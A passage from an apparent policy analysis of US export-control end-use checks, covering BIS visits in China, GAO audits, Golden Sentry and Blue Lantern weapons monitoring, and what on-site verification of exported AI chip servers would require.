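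BIS added 31 Chinese organizations to the Unverified List the same day, including several universities and the memory chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains that the second 60 days began immediately for organizations already on the list. That period ended on December 6. That day, BIS head Alan Estevez said at a public event that the policy was meant to improve behavior and that "we are seeing better behavior", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022).

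The number of visits did rise. BIS approved an average of 77 post-shipment verifications a year in China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2020 through 2022, and 206 a year in fiscal 2023 and 2024. Fiscal 2023 began six days before the policy, so the increase closely matches the policy's timing.

It fits other explanations too. China ended its coronavirus lockdowns in December 2022. In September 2024, Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of enforcement, said the better cooperation began when the lockdowns ended, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). Most of the three low years fell during the pandemic, which makes them a poor baseline. BIS also removed nine Chinese organizations from the Unverified List on the day the policy began, because it had been able to verify them, so China had probably started to allow some visits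 earlier. The figures also count checks that BIS approved, so they partly reflect how many checks it wanted to make.

The policy probably helped, because it gave Chinese companies a strong reason to press their government to allow visits. But the annual totals cannot show how much of the increase the policy caused. Monthly figures would be more informative, especially if they showed whether China allowed visits to the companies closest to a deadline before the others.

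Some visits were missed for reasons unrelated to China. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General blamed poor oversight at BIS for the 23 approved checks that never took place. BIS managers only learned from the auditors that these checks had been missed.

### Access to China in 2026

The basic arrangement is still in place. BIS has export control officers in Beijing, and license applications for listed goods worth over $50,000 generally require a statement from China's Ministry of Commerce, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. A licensed sale of H200 servers would easily exceed that value. Smuggled servers have no such statement, and BIS may not know which building to ask about, so the arrangement mainly gives BIS access to buyers who have declared themselves.

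It is unclear how many visits China now allows. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives a total of 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, up from about 1,400 the year before, but no figure for China. In June, the inspector general published a report with five years of totals for China and Hong Kong, after BIS had reviewed it and asked for other details to be removed. The old argument that publishing such figures would help violators is therefore weak for national totals.

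### The case for China's position

China told the US in the 1990s that visits to check computers already in the country raised concerns about its sovereignty. The objection had some basis, because states, including the US, generally do not let foreign officials investigate on their territory without permission. If Chinese officials wanted to inspect an American factory to see how it used Chinese magnets, Washington would probably insist on approving the visit and sending someone along. The Clinton administration said it could not get unannounced visits in any country.

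China also has practical reasons for caution. An officer who tours a chip factory or data center may see trade secrets, and the officer works for the agency that decides whether to cut off exports to the company. Some Chinese officials may reasonably regard the visits as a way to gather intelligence.

The October 2022 policy is especially hard on companies. A Chinese firm breaks its own country's rules if it admits an American officer without permission, but it can lose access to American goods if it waits for permission. BIS acknowledged that in such cases the risk comes from the host government's actions "rather than the actions of the entities themselves".

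The American reply is that nobody has a right to buy American chips, so the US can refuse to sell to buyers that China won't let it visit. For a program designer, this seems to be the stronger argument, because a buyer that officials cannot verify carries the same risk whoever is to blame. But it is a much better argument for refusing future sales than for demanding to inspect goods that the US sold without requiring inspections, like the 105 computers that reached China before June 1998.

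### Making access a condition of sale

The obvious remedy is to agree on access before anything ships. BIS tried this in June 2007 with the validated end-user program, which let selected Chinese companies receive certain goods without a license for each sale. An applicant had to list the goods and the sites that would receive them, promise to use the goods only for civilian purposes, keep records and agree to visits by American officials. A committee of several departments had to approve each applicant unanimously but could revoke approval by majority vote.

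The approach makes sense where a few buyers account for much of the trade. The first five companies, approved in October 2007, had received 18 percent of the value of licensed trade with China the year before. Sales of AI chips may be similarly concentrated.

However, the companies could not deliver the visits they had promised without the Chinese government's cooperation. The Commerce Department approved the companies without an agreement with China on visits, and that same month China introduced its rule against hosting foreign officials without permission. China then asked the US to approve no more companies until the two governments agreed on terms. The department requested one visit under the 2004 understanding, but the two governments postponed it while they negotiated. When GAO's staff came to China in March 2008, the American export control officer in Beijing did not know of any procedures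 for the visits.

GAO recommended suspending the program until there was an agreement. The Commerce Department refused because it believed the 2004 understanding was enough. But that understanding required statements from the Chinese government, and the program had not asked companies to get them. Some suppliers preferred to keep using ordinary licenses, and only about 6 percent of exports of chipmaking equipment to China went through the program in its first months.

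BIS revoked authorizations in China in September 2025. Three Chinese facilities lost their status at the end of that year, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). The reason BIS gave was that Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories in China had been receiving American equipment without licenses. It did not cite blocked visits.

In the fall of 2024, BIS opened a version of the program to data centers outside China and other embargoed countries. An approved data center could receive AI chips without a license for each sale if it accepted on-site reviews, reporting duties and security requirements. The weakness GAO found in 2008 could return, because a company in Malaysia cannot guarantee a visit that its government might forbid.

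The recent chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could avoid this problem because the host governments are parties to them and can grant access. BIS's annual report mentions "strong security conditions" but does not list them or say whether American officials may visit the data centers. Visiting rights matter most in the Emirates, where license-free sales leave the US with no application to delay until a visit takes place. Its main recourse there is to withdraw the exemption.

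The US can apply more pressure before goods ship than after. A buyer that refuses a pre-license check may not get the goods, while one that refuses a post-shipment verification keeps what it has and risks only future purchases. That risk may not worry a company that already owns enough servers for several years. Yet only 54 of BIS's 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025 were pre-license checks.

For large AI chip orders, BIS could combine the two by approving deliveries in stages. The Johor company might receive 25 of its 100 servers, and the exporter could ship the next 25 only after an officer had seen the first 25. If the buyer refused that visit, it would not receive the other 75. No delivery would follow the last 25 servers, so BIS would need another penalty for refusing a visit to see those, such as a ban on repairs and software updates.

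Exporters can also do some of the checking. When the Commerce Department approved the 16 computer licenses after agencies' objections in 1998 and 1999, it required each exporter to verify delivery and installation. A technician who installs servers is already inside the building and needs no special arrangement between governments. But the technician's employer has a reason to keep the customer happy, so BIS would still need to make its own visits to check the reports' accuracy.

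## What inspectors confirm on site

Even with full access, a visit confirms only what the officer examines. Commerce Department guidelines from the early 2000s, which GAO described in its 2004 report, required a visit to the company and told officials to determine five things:

- whether the goods are at the site
- whether the officials can account for the whole shipment
- whether the company uses the equipment as the license says
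- whether there are signs of impropriety
- whether the company's answers are evasive

To check the first two points in Johor, an officer would have to find and count 100 servers. The third is harder because the officer has to know what the license allows. The last two depend on the officer's judgment of people, and an honest manager who has never met a foreign official may well seem more nervous than a practiced smuggler.

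In fiscal years 2000 to 2002, 99 percent of the licenses that the Commerce Department approved for countries of concern had at least one condition. The department had 54 standard conditions and sometimes wrote new ones for a particular sale. One standard condition prohibited connecting the equipment to a wide-area network without American permission, and another prohibited military use. An officer can check for a network connection much more easily than for military use.

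The guidelines made the visit mandatory but only "strongly recommended" inspecting the goods, and they allowed records of where the goods had gone as an alternative. An agent could therefore follow the guidelines without seeing the goods. Agents also had little power to make demands. Special agents can make arrests and carry out warrants in the United States, but they can't conduct investigations during these visits abroad.

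### What GAO found in 428 trip reports

GAO read the trip reports and embassy cables for all 428 post-shipment verifications in its study to find out what agents did. It surveyed the 35 active special agents who had made such visits, and 26 replied. It also contacted 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia, and watched a Commerce Department team at work in Russia.

| Question | Result |
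|---|---|
| How many checks did officials rate favorable? | 82% of 428, or about 351 |
| How many checks took place at the importer's office instead of the user's? | 104, of which agents rated 57 favorable |
| How many favorable ratings did agents give without seeing the goods? | 62 |
| How many companies said officials neither asked about license conditions nor tried to verify them? | 9 of 25 |
| How many companies had a copy of the license conditions? | 5 of 25 |
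| How many agents had no training in several key technologies? | Over three-fourths of those who replied |

The trip reports are the best evidence here because they cover many checks and the agents wrote them. The company figures are much weaker. Even if the 25 companies were a random sample, the true share of companies that officials never asked about conditions could be from about 20 to 55 percent.

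The 57 favorable ratings from importers' offices and the 62 where no agent saw the goods may overlap, so together they total between 62 and 119. If these are no longer counted as favorable, the share of favorable checks drops from 82 percent to between 54 and 68 percent. They would not count as violations either, since most of those buyers may have been honest. But for up to a third of its favorable ratings, the Commerce Department relied on documents or on what people told its agents.

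For example, in January 2003 agents checked on a Russian company that had imported thermal imaging cameras, which can be used to inspect power lines but also to watch enemy troops. The company wanted the cameras for demonstrations and sales promotion around the country, and all but one were out in the field when the agents arrived. The agents could not inspect those cameras or see how anyone was using them, so they talked to company officials instead and rated the check favorable.

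The company's explanation was plausible, since demonstration cameras do travel. In other cases the buyer had built the goods into another product or used them up, so no inspector could have seen them. The mistake was giving these checks the same rating as one where the agent had seen everything. The department already had a better category, "limited," which it used when officials could not account for an entire shipment, as when an Indian company had moved a computer to its office in another city.

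In January 1999, auditors accompanied American embassy staff in Israel on five checks of high-performance computers, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Are Needed to Meet the Export Licensing Requirements* (1999). At one military base, they saw only three of the six computers. Staff at the base said the other three were at two other installations. The embassy staff rated the check favorable because they had no reason to suspect misuse, and told Washington to send a new request if it wanted the rest checked. The previous year, the embassy had canceled a check because it could not inspect equipment that had supposedly gone into two flight simulators.

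The embassy did disclose what it had not seen, but the rating alone did not show this. BIS's current three ratings do not include "limited", so an officer who finds 90 of 100 servers has no rating that describes the result well. For AI chips, BIS should record the number of chips the officer identified next to the number shipped.

### Training, and a check that worked

The agents who replied to the survey had mostly received training in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Over three-fourths had none in electronics, telecommunications, information security, sensors and lasers, marine systems or space propulsion. These fields accounted for 89 percent of the checks in countries of concern. Some agents did have training in these fields or knew one from experience, so the 89 percent figure doesn't measure how many checks untrained agents made. Still, 22 of the 26 agents said more training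 would help them.

About two-thirds of the agents said it was easy to assess compliance with license conditions for digital computers, general electrical equipment and machine tools. About three-fourths did not find it easy for toxic chemicals, biological pathogens or information systems, including software. An AI data center combines an easy category, computers, with a hard one, software. An agent can learn to recognize a server, but much of what matters about its use is in the software.

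Embassy staff were even less prepared in the 1990s. When the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General surveyed 27 overseas posts, 25 said their staff had received no formal training in end-use checks. The staff were commercial officers, whose main job was to promote American exports, and posts cited that work as the most common reason for late checks. The senior commercial officer in Tel Aviv said he liked the visits partly because they helped build good contacts with Israeli companies. An inspector who wants to stay on good terms with a company may hesitate to ask about missing computers. Export control officers now make most of the visits, which probably reduces this problem.

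GAO's own report contains the best counterexample. The Commerce Department put together a team of engineers from Commerce and the Defense Department to verify compliance with a license for chipmaking tools in China. In February 2003, the team spent a day studying the licensed equipment and learning how to tell whether the buyer was complying with the conditions. They then examined the equipment in China and concluded that the company had complied.

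One success does not show how often such teams would catch a violation, and nobody independently tested the engineers' conclusion. But the preparation took only a day, and it worked because the team had to learn only one type of equipment and knew which conditions to look for. A special agent on an ordinary trip might see chemicals in the morning and lasers in the afternoon. In the second half of 2003, the department sent teams on three trips to India and Hong Kong, each with about 40 checks.

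The department also introduced one-day training for its agents before each trip. By December 2003, two agents had received it.

### The Commerce Department's reply

The Commerce Department agreed with GAO's recommendations but thought GAO expected too much of the visits. In a letter GAO printed with its report, the department wrote that a visit can show that goods reached the stated user for the stated purpose, but that it can't verify compliance with every license condition and is valid only for "one point in time". The department argued that visits also help officials decide on later license applications and are one of several tools, alongside prosecutions and talks with industry.

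GAO answered that the department's own June 2000 guidance called these visits the first line of defense against illegal transfers of goods after export. GAO did soften the report's title, changing "little assurance" in the draft to "limited assurance" in the published version.

The department was right about what a visit can do, but it should therefore claim less for a favorable rating. Its favorable ratings were overstated even as accounts of the day of the visit. In a note to its letter, the department accepted that the checks GAO cited as examples should not have been rated favorable, and said that they would not be under its new procedures.

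The written procedures did change. By June 2006, GAO considered all three of its recommendations implemented. Agents had to carry the license conditions and report whether they had verified compliance with them. A visit counted as successful only if the agent could check compliance. A new regulation required exporters to tell the end user about the conditions in writing.

### What the files contained two decades later

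GAO had looked at whether agents inspected the goods, while in later audits the inspector general looked at whether BIS kept the evidence.

In its May 2026 audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed the files for 157 of the Russia-related checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023. For 111 of them (71 percent), BIS's official case system lacked shipping records or evidence from the site. Staff later supplied additional documents for 79 of the 111. They could find no documents for seven, not even the trip report. The audit does not say what happened with the other 25.

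The supervisor who decides the rating relies on the case system, but specialists sometimes left out photographs, emails or shipping documents, and BIS's guidance explicitly required only the trip report. Without the photographs, the supervisor can't tell whether the officer found what they were looking for. Before a visit, specialists try to get the license with its conditions, the export declaration, the invoice or other shipping documents, and a description or pictures of the product. None of these is mandatory, and an officer without them may not know exactly what to look for.

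The 71 percent figure can't be generalized to all of BIS's checks because the auditors took every unfavorable and unverified check but only 25 of the 544 favorable ones, which they picked by judgment. They also did not break the 111 down by rating, so records could be missing for all 25 favorable checks or for none.

The audit also does not show that the visits themselves were poor. An officer may have counted and photographed every item, and the specialist may then have kept the pictures on another drive. The 79 recovered files suggest that this was common. But in the case system, a careful visit whose photographs were lost looks the same as a careless visit where none were taken, and BIS may lose the evidence for good when a specialist leaves. BIS has agreed to require staff to keep supporting documents in one place.

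A check that is valid only for one point in time needs a recorded date. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts* (2020) found that specialists often did not record the date of the visit. For 1,440 of the 3,106 checks completed in fiscal 2015 to 2017, the system showed the same opening and closing date, which made it hard to tell when a check had begun. Final ratings can also take a long time. Among the checks in China and Hong Kong that the same office examined in June 2026, 38 had been open for more than a year, though officers had already made the visits for most of them.

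### What a favorable rating proves

The official meaning of "favorable" has changed at least twice. In the early 2000s, it meant that the goods were at the location on the license and that officials had found no discrepancy between their actual and stated use, which is roughly what a good visit can establish. The 2020 audit defines it as a judgment that the buyer is a reliable recipient of American goods, which is partly a prediction. The current standard is full compliance, which is a stronger claim still.

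In practice, a favorable rating proves only that an official reported no problem and a supervisor accepted the report. How much it should reassure anyone depends on how likely the visit was to uncover a diversion. Let *d* be the share of visited buyers who have diverted goods and *s* the chance that a visit exposes such a buyer. If honest buyers always pass, the risk that remains after a favorable rating is

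*d*(1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *ds*)

Suppose that 10 percent of the visited buyers have diverted goods. If officers inspect everything and catch 80 percent of the diverters, the chance that a buyer with a favorable rating has diverted goods falls to about 2 percent. If they only talk to the importer and catch 10 percent, it falls only to about 9 percent. These numbers are invented, but the case system would record the same favorable rating after either visit. Readers of BIS's statistics need to know how many ratings came from each kind of visit, and BIS does not publish that.

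A report on the Johor data center would therefore be much more useful to a supervisor if it described what the officer saw, in terms that someone else could check later, than if it declared "full compliance". For example, it could record that on March 3 the officer chose 20 servers at random, read the serial numbers of the 160 chips inside, and matched all of them to the exporter's list. It could also note that the officer saw the other 80 servers but did not open them, and had no evidence about who was using any of the 100 servers.

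### What an inspector of an AI data center would need

Inspectors first need a list of serial numbers from the exporter before the visit. Without it, an officer can confirm that the buyer has 100 servers but not that they are the 100 that were exported. A buyer could borrow machines for the day or show the same ones at two sites. The list should cover the chips as well as the servers, because someone could remove a server's eight chips and leave its case and label in place. It should also include the manufacturer's repair records, because chips fail and even an honest buyer will have some replacements that do not match the original list.

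The officer also needs access to the racks and has to choose which servers to check. Suppose the Johor company has resold 50 of its 100 servers and put similar-looking machines in their place. An officer who checks the serial numbers of five randomly chosen servers has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one substitute. If the company has resold only 10, the officer has to check 20 for a 90 percent chance. These figures assume that the officer can open the machines, or have the chips report their own serial numbers, and that the numbers are genuine. If the company picks the servers, the chance could be zero even if the officer checks many.

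Random selection also makes a visit to a large site manageable, because how many serial numbers an officer must read depends mainly on how small a diversion the officer wants to catch. If the buyer has replaced 10 percent of the chips in a 100,000-chip data center, a random sample of about 30 will include at least one substitute 96 percent of the time. Catching a diversion of 0.1 percent, or 100 chips, with similar confidence would take a sample of about 3,000.

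If the buyer says some of the servers are at another site, the officer should go there or record them as not seen. The Israeli base may have been telling the truth about its other three computers, but a buyer who had sold them could have said the same thing. Servers are heavier than thermal cameras and there is little reason to move them, so the officer should treat their location as an open question until someone has checked the other site.

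Technical training is probably the easiest requirement to meet. Most of the chips BIS worries about come from a few manufacturers and are sold in a limited number of server models, so a small team could learn to recognize them about as quickly as the engineers learned their chipmaking tools in 2003. The officers would need to tell a controlled chip from an older one in a similar case, and notice when a server that is supposedly running has no power or network connection. They should also be able to judge whether the site's electricity and cooling could support the number of machines the buyer claims to run.

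That training would mainly help with the first two points on the old Commerce Department list, the presence of the goods and the size of the shipment. To judge how the goods are used, the officer would also need someone who could tell whether the data center's contracts and computing records were genuine.

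## Monitoring exported weapons

The Defense Department's Golden Sentry program keeps a list of serial numbers for American missiles, night vision devices and other sensitive equipment, and officials are supposed to count each item every year. An inspector of AI chips would need the same kind of list. The State Department's Blue Lantern program works more like BIS's checks. Officials pick a few hundred sales a year and ask whether the buyer is genuine and has the goods.

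### Blue Lantern

A Blue Lantern check can take place before the State Department approves a license, between approval and shipment, or after delivery. Officials use a watch list of about 295,000 names to help choose cases. In fiscal 2025 they reviewed 173,514 matches between the list and parties to proposed exports, but started just over 390 checks, about one for every 440 matches. These figures come from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a law firm's summary of the department's annual report.

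The department closed more than 350 cases that year and rated about 95 of them, or 27 percent, unfavorable. In fiscal 2024, it closed 341 and rated 123, or 36 percent, unfavorable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*. The unfavorable rate was above 40 percent in fiscal 2019, according to the firm's *Defense Export End-Use Checks Continue to Find Problems*, and below a third in fiscal 2022, according to its *Defense Export Checks Find Rate of Problems Holding Steady*.

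| Leading reasons for an unfavorable result | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Negative information about a foreign party, or an unreliable one | 27 | 29 |
| No confirmation that the party ordered or received the goods | 10 | 20 |
| No confirmation that the party exists | 1 | 9 |
| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |
| Party not covered by the license | 22 | not listed |
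| Unauthorized re-export or transfer | 4 | not listed |

The 2025 reasons add up to 118, more than the number of unfavorable cases, so some cases must have had several.

The State Department uses "unfavorable" more broadly than BIS does. Of the 118 reasons listed for unfavorable results in 2025, 84 were refusals or failures to confirm something, and BIS would probably have rated most such cases unverified. Blue Lantern's 27 percent is therefore best compared with the 19.5 percent for BIS's Russia-related checks, counting unverified results as problems. Neither figure is a rate of diversion; in 2024, only four of the listed reasons were unauthorized re-exports or transfers.

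There is only weak evidence for the law firm's headline claim that compliance improved in 2025. The department started about a third more checks than the year before, so it may have included sales that looked less suspicious. Refusals also rose sharply. The regional rates are even harder to interpret. The unfavorable rate in South and Central Asia rose from 16.7 percent to 50 percent, but the department had started only about six checks there in fiscal 2024, so the earlier rate could reflect a single bad result.

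Blue Lantern counts a refusal to answer questions against the buyer. This seems worth copying, because the buyer is usually the only one who can present the goods for inspection.

### How Golden Sentry counts weapons

Most weapons under Golden Sentry get only routine monitoring. American military staff at each embassy must make at least one routine check per quarter, which they do during other work, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). For example, staff visiting a foreign base might see American helicopters in for maintenance and file a report.

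Enhanced monitoring is much stricter. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency, or DSCA, which runs the program, requires security assessments of the buyer's storage sites and inventories by serial number. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024), by the Defense Department's inspector general, describes how this works in peacetime:

1. The Defense Department designates a type of weapon for enhanced monitoring because it contains sensitive technology, is easy to divert, or could do serious harm in the wrong hands. There are now 21 such types.
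2. The buyer's government accepts the monitoring in its agreement with the United States, and promises to report losses.
3. The Army, Navy or Air Force sends the serial numbers to DSCA, whose help desk enters each weapon in a database.
4. Within 90 days of the weapons' arrival, embassy staff inspect every one and record its serial number.
5. The staff repeat the count at least once a year. One official told GAO that he always checks the seals on missile containers, and examines the missile for tampering if a seal is broken.
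6. The buyer reports each weapon it fires, loses or destroys, and the staff mark that serial number as inactive.

If a weapon misses its 90-day or yearly count, the database marks it "delinquent", meaning that its inventory is overdue.

If inspectors count every weapon, they don't have to choose which buyers to check. The count should reveal a missing missile even if nobody suspected the buyer. But this works only if the inventory list is complete and someone removes weapons from it once they no longer exist, and neither condition was met in Ukraine.

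Even a perfect count shows only which weapons were present on the day of the visit, and it reveals little about how they are used. GAO found in 2022 that Golden Sentry's activities were not designed to detect whether a government used weapons for unauthorized purposes. A registry of AI chips built on the same model would also fail to detect unauthorized use.

### Ukraine

In February 2022, days before Russia's full-scale invasion, the State Department ordered most of its staff out of the embassy in Kyiv and the American military suspended inspections. Weapons then arrived much faster than anyone counted them. On June 2, 2023, Ukraine had at least $1.699 billion worth of weapons under enhanced monitoring, and the inventory was overdue for $1.005 billion (59 percent) of that.

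An overdue inventory means that nobody recorded a count in time, not that weapons were diverted. The inspector general wrote that looking for diversion was beyond the scope of its evaluation. Many of the overdue missiles had probably been fired at Russian forces. Ukraine reported how many it had used but at first left out the serial numbers, so the database still listed thousands of spent missiles as active.

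The figure was also too low in one respect, because a weapon missing from the database could not be counted as overdue. On March 23, 2022, the Army emailed DSCA a list of serial numbers that included Stinger gripstocks, the reusable trigger units for a shoulder-fired missile. The help desk overlooked the email and did not enter the numbers until 14 months later. In February 2023, more than half of the gripstocks the US had given Ukraine were not in the database.

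DoD OIG also drew two samples, which are more informative than the dollar total. The first contained only gripstocks and Javelin launch units, which are reusable.

| | Reusable launch equipment, entered before October 2022 | All types, entered October 2022 to February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the sample | 129 | 174 |
| Counted by Americans in a neighboring country | 1 | 47 |
| Counted by Americans in Ukraine | 7 | 15 |
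| Counted by Ukrainian forces | 0 | 73 |
| Not counted | 121 (94%) | 39 (22%) |

The 94 percent figure is the most worrying in the evaluation. The firing of missiles cannot explain it, and this equipment had been in the database longest. The equipment is also the closest match to AI servers, since neither is used up in operation. Some of the launchers had surely been destroyed in combat, but the database could not show which ones.

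### Why the overdue share fell

The share of weapons overdue for inventory fell from 87 percent on February 10, 2023, to 60 percent on June 2 and 56 percent on July 12. It fell for several reasons, only some of which involved counting more weapons.

The Americans had moved staff to logistics hubs in a neighboring country, where they could count weapons before these crossed the border. This helped even though the team had only one American employee and three local staff in March 2023. DSCA also supplied barcode scanners, 10 of which went to Ukrainian forces. In December 2022, DSCA changed its rules to let a government at war do its own inventories and report the results. Ukraine agreed to count its night vision devices twice a year and everything else quarterly.

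Part of the improvement came from better record-keeping. In February 2023, American officials in Ukraine knew of thousands of Ukrainian counts that nobody had uploaded to the database. By June, uploading took about two days. Entering the old counts allowed DSCA to reduce the overdue share without any new weapons checks.

New deliveries probably also lowered the overdue share. The inspector general notes that the rate improved despite the arrival of new weapons, but a weapon cannot be overdue in its first 90 days in the database. Suppose Ukraine has 100 weapons, of which 87 are overdue, and receives 45 more. The overdue share drops to 60 percent (87 of 145) before anyone counts a weapon. The public version of the evaluation redacts the numbers of weapons, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the real decline came from new deliveries. A chip program should publish the number of overdue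 items and how long they have been overdue, because a fast-growing inventory can lower the percentage even if no overdue items are checked.

In the second sample, 135 items had been counted, 73 of them by Ukrainian forces. Self-reporting was reasonable for Ukraine, which had strong reason to cooperate because it depended on further American deliveries. It also exposed gaps in the American records. Thirty-two of the 174 items had come from other countries that had bought them from the US, and DSCA entered at least seven of these in its records only after Ukrainian soldiers had scanned them. But a scan proves only that someone had a readable barcode, so self-reported counts would need surprise visits to back them up.

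The Defense Department's policy office objected to the evaluation, arguing that a perfectly accurate, up-to-date inventory isn't feasible in a war and that the US could reasonably conclude that Ukraine was complying with its obligations. The first point is clearly right about the front line, where no one can safely count missiles. But the war doesn't explain an overlooked email, the wrong dates for the next inventory of 73 of the 174 sampled items, or the database's due dates in 1970 and 2043. GAO had reported the faulty dates in 2019, more than two years before the invasion.

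### What officials know about Ukraine now

In mid-2026, the US military command for Europe still said it had found no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse of American weapons in Ukraine, according to USAID OIG's *Lead IG Report to the U.S. Congress* (2026). This is somewhat reassuring, since the war had lasted more than four years and many people were looking for such cases. However, the statement does not cover weapons that Russia captured, which count as combat losses. Officials also depend on Ukraine to report losses, and early reports were late. Five reports on 44 lost or destroyed night vision devices arrived an average of 246 days after the loss, although the agreements allowed only 30.

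The State Department monitors a smaller stock of equipment that it gave Ukraine directly or licensed for sale. This equipment is worth $311.7 million, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *State Department OIG Releases Review on End-Use Monitoring in Ukraine*. The department's inspector general found that the embassy had made only limited in-person checks. The department's bureau for law enforcement aid lost its outside monitoring contractor in March 2023 and was still seeking a replacement in June 2026.

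War also disrupted the counts in Israel, which has a much longer history of buying American weapons. DoD OIG's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) examined those counts. In November 2024, officials were properly tracking only 44 percent of the weapons available for inspection, according to Dayton Daily News. Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025) reports that the investigators blamed staff shortages and changed conditions in Israel. Spent missiles presumably don't explain the shortfall, since they would not count as "available for inspection". Both wars suggest that a serial number inventory needs spare staff, because the counts lapse when deliveries surge and travel becomes dangerous.

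### What happens to suspected violations

An inventory or a visit produces only a suspicion, which someone must then investigate. For weapons that the US government transfers, the State Department is responsible for investigating, but it relies mainly on the Defense Department to notice problems. In February 2025, DSCA's tracker contained 158 incidents, most of them reported since 2019. According to GAO's review, the State Department could say little about them.

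| Status in the tracker | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Closed, with a clear finding | 32 |
| Closed, with some information but no clear finding | 30 |
| Closed, with no information on findings | 43 |
| Open, with some information on progress | 20 |
| Open, with no information on progress | 33 |

The tracker contained a clear answer for only 30 percent of the closed cases. Of the 53 open cases, 23 had reached the State Department more than three years earlier.

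In one case, the State Department learned in April 2022 that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The tracker contained the missile's serial number and showed the case as closed in 2024, but the official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated it. In another, someone had allegedly transferred an American military vehicle to a terrorist organization in February 2020. Five years later the case was still open, and the official responsible did not remember it.

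The State Department has told Congress about three violations since 2019. The law requires it to report promptly when a substantial violation "may have occurred", but officials said they typically consider reporting only after they have confirmed one. The gap between 158 incidents and three reports probably looks worse than it is, because many incidents are minor, such as a storage room with the wrong type of lock. The more serious problem is that the department could not show whether it had assessed the incidents against the legal test, beyond the three it reported.

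Some suspicions reach the State Department late or not at all, because it has never defined which incidents should be reported to it. Seventeen incidents reached it more than a month after they reached DSCA. Embassy staff in four countries told GAO that they might ask the foreign government to fix a security problem before reporting it. A Defense Department official said staff might not report badly stored night vision devices for fear of harming relations with the host country. The commercial officers who once carried out BIS's checks had a similar conflict of interest.

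GAO also examined 12 incidents, each involving a different foreign partner. While those incidents were under investigation, the US approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those partners. The officials who approved the sales may not have known about the incidents. This does not prove that any sale was a mistake, since GAO chose the cases to illustrate different kinds of incident and one turned out not to be a violation. The State Department accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, including deadlines for investigations and written findings.

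### Who found the best-known diversions

GAO counted how some of the 158 incidents came to light. By its count, foreign governments reported 15 themselves, news reports or social media revealed 12 (less than a tenth of the total), DSCA's inspection visits found 4, and intelligence revealed 2. State Department officials said they learn of violations mainly from monitoring by embassy staff.

In one famous case, CNN reported in February 2019 that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had passed American-made armored vehicles and other weapons to militias in Yemen, and that some had ended up with the Houthi rebels the two governments were fighting. Both governments had promised not to transfer the weapons without American permission. Reporters made the case public by following the equipment on the ground. In two of the three violations that the State Department reported to Congress, a hostile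 armed group was also operating American vehicles, though GAO does not name the country.

Conflict Armament Research, a British group, works more systematically. Its investigators photograph the markings on weapons that soldiers or police have captured. They then ask the manufacturer who first bought each item, ask that buyer where it went, and continue until someone cannot or will not answer. An inquiry into a diversion should start with the last confirmed owner. The Intercept's *The State Department Isn't Telling Congress* notes that the group used such methods to trace the Islamic State's ammunition to dozens of countries.

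In its 2017 report on the Islamic State's weapons, the group described an anti-tank missile made in the European Union and sold to the US Army. Iraqi forces recovered it from the Islamic State about two months after it left the factory. An annual inventory would have been far too slow to prevent this diversion. Golden Sentry would not have covered the missile anyway, because the United States had bought it and passed it on.

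These cases show that officials can miss serious diversions or keep quiet about them. They do not prove that outsiders find more diversions than officials do, because journalists publish what they find while officials record it in a tracker the public cannot see, so the best-known cases will mostly be the journalists'. Outsiders do have the advantage of starting where the diverted goods turn up, while an inspector starts with the declared owner.

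Field tracing still depends on official and commercial records. A serial number in a photograph is useful only if the manufacturer can say who bought the item. Tracing also requires physical access to the goods, which is much easier to get for a captured rifle than for a chip in a locked data center.

### Swiss and German visits

Switzerland and Germany both began visiting foreign buyers after outsiders exposed a diversion. In 2012, a Swiss newspaper published a photograph of a Swiss-made hand grenade in Syria. An inquiry found that the United Arab Emirates had bought the grenades almost a decade earlier and given some to Jordan, from where they probably reached Syria. Later that year, Switzerland changed its rules so it could require buyers to accept inspections.

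Swiss officials have since made only a handful of visits in a typical year. On one of them, inspectors could find only nine of the 40 small arms that Switzerland had sold to Lebanon. The Swiss government announced in 2020 that it would approve no more arms exports to the country. The inspectors had a short list of weapons and asked to see all of them. When the buyer could not produce the other 31, the inspectors did not need to prove where they had gone.

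In 2010, the peace activist Jürgen Grässlin filed a criminal complaint accusing the German gunmaker Heckler & Koch of supplying assault rifles to parts of Mexico that its export licenses excluded. A German court convicted two former employees and fined the company in 2019. The German government had already adopted a pilot program of inspection visits in 2015, mainly for small arms sold outside the EU and NATO, and its inspectors made the first visit, in India, in 2017.

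Germany has also made only a few visits a year, and in the early ones the inspectors found all the weapons they had come to see. These results are weak evidence of how common diversion is, because the visits were few and not random, and the host governments knew about them in advance.

The right to visit also applies only to sales made under the new terms, so German inspectors cannot use it to look for the rifles that went to Mexico.

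## Checks in transshipment hubs

Swiss and German inspectors visited buyers who had promised to keep the weapons they bought. In a transshipment hub, an export control officer often visits a trading company that buys goods to resell. If its storeroom is empty, the company may simply have resold the goods in the normal course of business.

American and Hong Kong officials told GAO that smugglers conceal a few illegal deals among large volumes of fast-moving commercial goods. When GAO reviewed export enforcement in March 2012, American exporters were sending almost 3 million shipments abroad each month, and Hong Kong, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had three of the world's ten busiest ports.

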